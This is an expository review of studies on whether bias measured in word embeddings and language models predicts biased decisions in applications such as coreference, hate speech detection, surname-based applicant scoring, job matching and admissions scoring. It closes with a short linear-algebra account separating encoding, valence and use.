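A more demanding test is to raise or lower an embedding's bias and see whether a system built on it also changes. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues did this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), using word2vec and fastText in English and Spanish.

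1. Train an embedding on Wikipedia or on tweets.
2. Lower its bias by deleting some stereotypical sentences before training, or by moving chosen pairs of vectors together or apart afterwards. Reverse either method to raise the bias.
3. Compute the WEAT effect size for each version.
4. Train a system on each version, keeping the word vectors fixed, and compare its accuracy for different groups.

One system worked out whom a pronoun refers to, a task called coreference resolution, and the other detected hate speech. For each, the researchers compared precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of true cases it finds.

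"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" compared bias measured in word embeddings with bias in the applications that use them. Across hundreds of trained models, it found no relationship that held in every setting. In the pronoun task, the two measures had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec embeddings and none with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was positive when the researchers adjusted the word vectors after training, but negative when they deleted sentences from the training text beforehand. The paper recommends testing applications directly for bias.

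The English tests used words for careers, mathematics, science, family and the arts. Only the Spanish test on migrants measured valence, by comparing names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and it found no positive correlation overall. That test was weak because its names came from a study of upper-class and lower-class names, which stood in for migration, and because names are rare in tweets, where people use account handles instead. So its result does not establish that valence has no effect.

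### Matching the words to the task

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the WEAT and the applications had measured different biases. A test of whether words for boys are closer to words for mathematics may reveal little about a system that confuses doctors and secretaries. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and took the WEAT's words from the data used to test each application. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the accuracy measures.

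| Application and bias | Words in the WEAT | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | Jobs and pronouns from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Pronouns, gender | Career, mathematics and science lists | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender | Words from the tweets | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech, race | Words from the tweets | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 |
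| Hate speech, race | Names, pleasant and unpleasant words | −0.07 to 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For pronouns, changing the word lists raised the correlation from near zero to near 0.9. This is another favourable case, because the system has to link a pronoun to a job and the matched WEAT measures how close the two are. Even so, some embeddings with a WEAT score of zero had an accuracy gap of about 0.1.

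In hate speech detection, matching the words helped much less. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hateful, so the detector has to learn more than the positions of single words in the embedding. There may still be a weak effect. A detector that associates a group with hatefulness should flag more of the group's tweets, which raises recall for that group and lowers precision. With the matched words, all eight WEAT correlations for precision and recall have the predicted sign, but only one is significant at the 5% level and the eight are not independent.

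The last row of the table is the closest to a test of valence, and it shows no relationship. But the racial comparison uses tweets written in a style typical of white or African American users, and these need not contain anyone's name. How strongly an embedding associates *Jamal* with pleasant words may therefore have little to do with how a detector classifies tweets in either style.

The choice of data matters in language models too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examines a measure of gender bias in a model's internal vectors that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic measures. When the researchers computed it on a different dataset from the one used for the task, it explained only 2.5% of the variance in an extrinsic measure.

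### Chilean surnames and applicants' scores

A language model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions about people. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with surnames that suggest social class in Chile. Ten surnames were elite, ten were common and ten were rare. The rare surnames were included to check that the models weren't just reacting to unusual names.

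In the association test, each model divided 100 points between levels of university prestige, and between types of secondary school, for a person with a given surname. In the decision test, it scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Every profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and only the name changed between versions. The table shows how much higher the elite surnames scored than the common ones.

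| Model | Association with high status (points) | Decision score (points) | Decision score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.07 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.54 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.03 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.15 | 0.095 |
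| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −1.27 | −0.034 |

Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the decision effect is 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.6 to 0.8. Using standard deviations instead of raw points changes the correlation to about −0.19, because a standard deviation is about 1.5 points in Llama and 28 in GPT-5.4 Mini. Across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, the correlation is 0.065.

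The effect sizes are more informative than these correlations. Gemini gave elite surnames 62 extra status points but then scored people with those surnames almost exactly the same as everyone else. Abdullah X specified in advance that any effect smaller than 0.10 standard deviations would count as negligible, and statistical tests showed that the effects for five models, including Gemini and Claude, were below that limit. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to show this, and Llama's effect was close to the limit.

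One model, Qwen, scored the same profiles lower when a surname was visible, by about 3 points for elite and common surnames and 6 for rare ones. Comparing only elite and common surnames would not have shown this drop.

The study measured status rather than valence, and it used the models' answers rather than their vectors. People don't necessarily see a high-status group as pleasant, since they can resent an elite. Planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts never took place because spending had passed a preset limit of $6.75. Still, the results show that a model that can state an association won't necessarily use it. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly loose link in five language models, where the correlation between bias in the written reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6.

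### Embeddings in job matching

Recruitment platforms use embeddings to match people with jobs. A typical program turns each profile and job description into a vector and ranks the profiles by their similarity to the job description.

In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) audited six publicly available or specially fine-tuned embedding models with 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions. Yadav measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession, and a higher value counted as less bias. For the E5 model, the value fell from 0.776 to 0.599 after fine-tuning by knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's output. Fine-tuning E5 to separate relevant from irrelevant documents made no significant difference.

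Distillation may have made all biographies less alike, including those of two men, so the fall in similarity between men's and women's biographies doesn't necessarily mean more gender bias. The measure can't detect this because it doesn't compare biographies within each gender. When Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the directions of greatest variation, the effect became unstable and sometimes reversed. A separate test of stereotypes about professions pointed toward more bias after distillation, but the cosine difference was only about 0.01.

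Yadav also describes a statistical error that can easily affect such audits. An early version of the analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent observations, although each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so a difference of 0.0046 had a p-value near zero. The corrected analysis compares the 28 professions instead. The audit can't show whether any candidate would lose a place, because it measured neither valence nor actual rankings.

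Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) measured rankings in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. They work at Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, and generated 4,019 artificial profiles based on patterns in its data. For each of 669 profiles, they made a twin that differed only in markers of gender, such as pronouns and job titles. They used eleven models to rank both versions against the same competitors for 200 project descriptions. The table shows results for five of the models.

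| Model | English: average change in rank | French: average change in rank | French: top-ten overlap | French: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.41 | 525 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| Nomic Embed (v2) | 0.01 | 198 | 0.42 | −0.82 |
| Arctic Embed (medium) | 0.00 | 162 | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.04 | 114 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.46 | 106 | 0.83 | −0.22 |

The overlap is the number of cases in which both versions reached the top ten, divided by the number in which at least one did. The direction ranges from −1, where changes in rank always favour the masculine version, to 1, where they always favour the feminine one. It doesn't measure how many places the rank changes by, so it needs to be read together with the change in rank. In English, Qwen3 has a direction of 0.98, so changes almost always favour the feminine version, but the average change is less than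 half a place.

English and Dutch rankings barely moved in any model, while French, Spanish and German rankings often moved a lot. Most of the large changes were far below the ranks a recruiter would look at, but the overlap shows that the top ten changed too. Arctic Embed (v2, large) also had the best search results of all eleven models on these project descriptions, so accuracy and fairness didn't conflict there.

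These changes can occur without any difference in valence. A French job title has a different form for a woman, and the form used in the project description may be closer to the masculine one. The stable result in English doesn't extend to names, because the researchers did not vary them as a gender signal. They cite an earlier audit that put names associated with race and gender into English résumés and found significant disparities.

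### Admissions scores with an added bias

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) show how a decision can depend on gender when the embedding encodes gender but the bias has another source. They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the résumés, essays, transcripts and letters from 1,112 real applications to a master's programme into vectors. A simple linear model could predict gender from these vectors with an AUC of 99.6%, which means that, given one man's and one woman's application, it would almost always tell which was which. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other obvious signals with neutral ones, the AUC was still 81.2%.

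They then added an artificial bias to the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20. Men's scores went up by $b$ points on average and women's went down by $b$. A model trained on the altered scores rated each application in two versions, one that appeared to come from a man and one from a woman. The average advantage of the male version should be

$$-0.67+2b\times 0.912$$

The 0.912 is how much changing the applicant's apparent gender shifts the vector-based estimate of the probability that the applicant is a man. If the vectors contained no information about gender, this shift would be zero and the model couldn't pass on the added bias in this way. With $b=1$, the male version gains about 1.15 points. With $b=2.5$, hardly any women remained among the top fifth of applicants.

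The −0.67 means that women had an advantage even before the researchers added any bias. They attribute this to the embedding missing useful information that is related to gender, so gender serves as a substitute for it. When they added 396 specific measures, such as grades in particular courses and years of work experience, this advantage almost disappeared. A model using only those measures had virtually no gender bias at any value of $b$.

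In this simulation, bias in the training scores and gender information in the vectors were enough to produce unequal ratings. The programme did not use the model to admit anyone, and the study did not test whether the vectors of men's or women's applications were closer to pleasant words.

### Encoding, valence and use

The admissions study separates three properties that discussions of bias often treat as one. Let $s$ be the average change in an application's vector when its apparent gender changes, $v$ a valence direction of length 1, and $\theta$ the weights a linear model uses to score applications.

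- The embedding encodes gender if $s$ is not zero.
- It attaches valence to gender if $v\cdot s$ is not zero.
- The decision depends on gender if $\theta\cdot s$ is not zero.

As Isley and colleagues prove for linear models, $\theta\cdot s$ is exactly the average difference in score between the two versions. To see what a valence test can predict, split the weights into a part along the valence direction and a perpendicular part, $\theta=\beta v+u$. The difference in score is then

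$$\theta\cdot s=\beta\,(v\cdot s)+u\cdot s$$

A valence test measures only $v\cdot s$, so the same test result can go with opposite outcomes when two decisions use different directions. Suppose $v\cdot s$ is 0.05 in men's favour (again with invented numbers). If $\beta$ is 2 and $u\cdot s$ is 0.01, men gain $2 \times 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11$. If the decision hardly uses valence, with $\beta$ at 0.1, and $u\cdot s$ is −0.04, the sum is $0.1 \times 0.05 - 0.04 = -0.035$, so men lose 0.035.

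### When a lean should carry through

A sentiment lean should affect results most when a system ranks by similarity and the query is pleasant or unpleasant. In a search for *a trustworthy person*, the query's vector takes the place of $\theta$ and has a large component along the valence direction. That component is probably small in a search for *a plumber*, so associations between gender and occupation should matter more than sentiment there. This may limit what sentiment tests can predict about job matching, even though job matching ranks by similarity.

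Training a system on a task makes it harder to predict whether associations in its embeddings will affect its decisions, because the system learns new weights. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* cites a 2022 study by Steed and colleagues in which reducing bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discriminatory outcomes afterwards. Sentiment classifiers are an exception, because training on a sentiment lexicon is designed to give valence a large weight. Training can also create a bias that no valence test would have found, as the altered admissions scores did.

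An association should also affect a decision less when the model has more other evidence. In Speer's word-averaging classifier, changing *Emily* to *Shaniqua* moved the score of a four-word sentence by 2.7 points. In a profile of 142 words, the average length in the Malt data, the same change would move the score by less than 0.08. This dilution may be weaker in contextual models, which don't simply average words and in which a name can influence the vectors of everything after it. The Chilean profiles, which gave the models plenty of relevant evidence, fit this pattern, but none of these studies tested it by varying the amount of evidence.

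Even a weakened effect can change who is selected when candidates are nearly equal and places are limited. A score difference of 0.08 can push someone just above the cut-off below it, even though it would not affect the result for someone far above. An audit should therefore report both the average difference in score and how many people cross the cut-off when only their apparent group changes.
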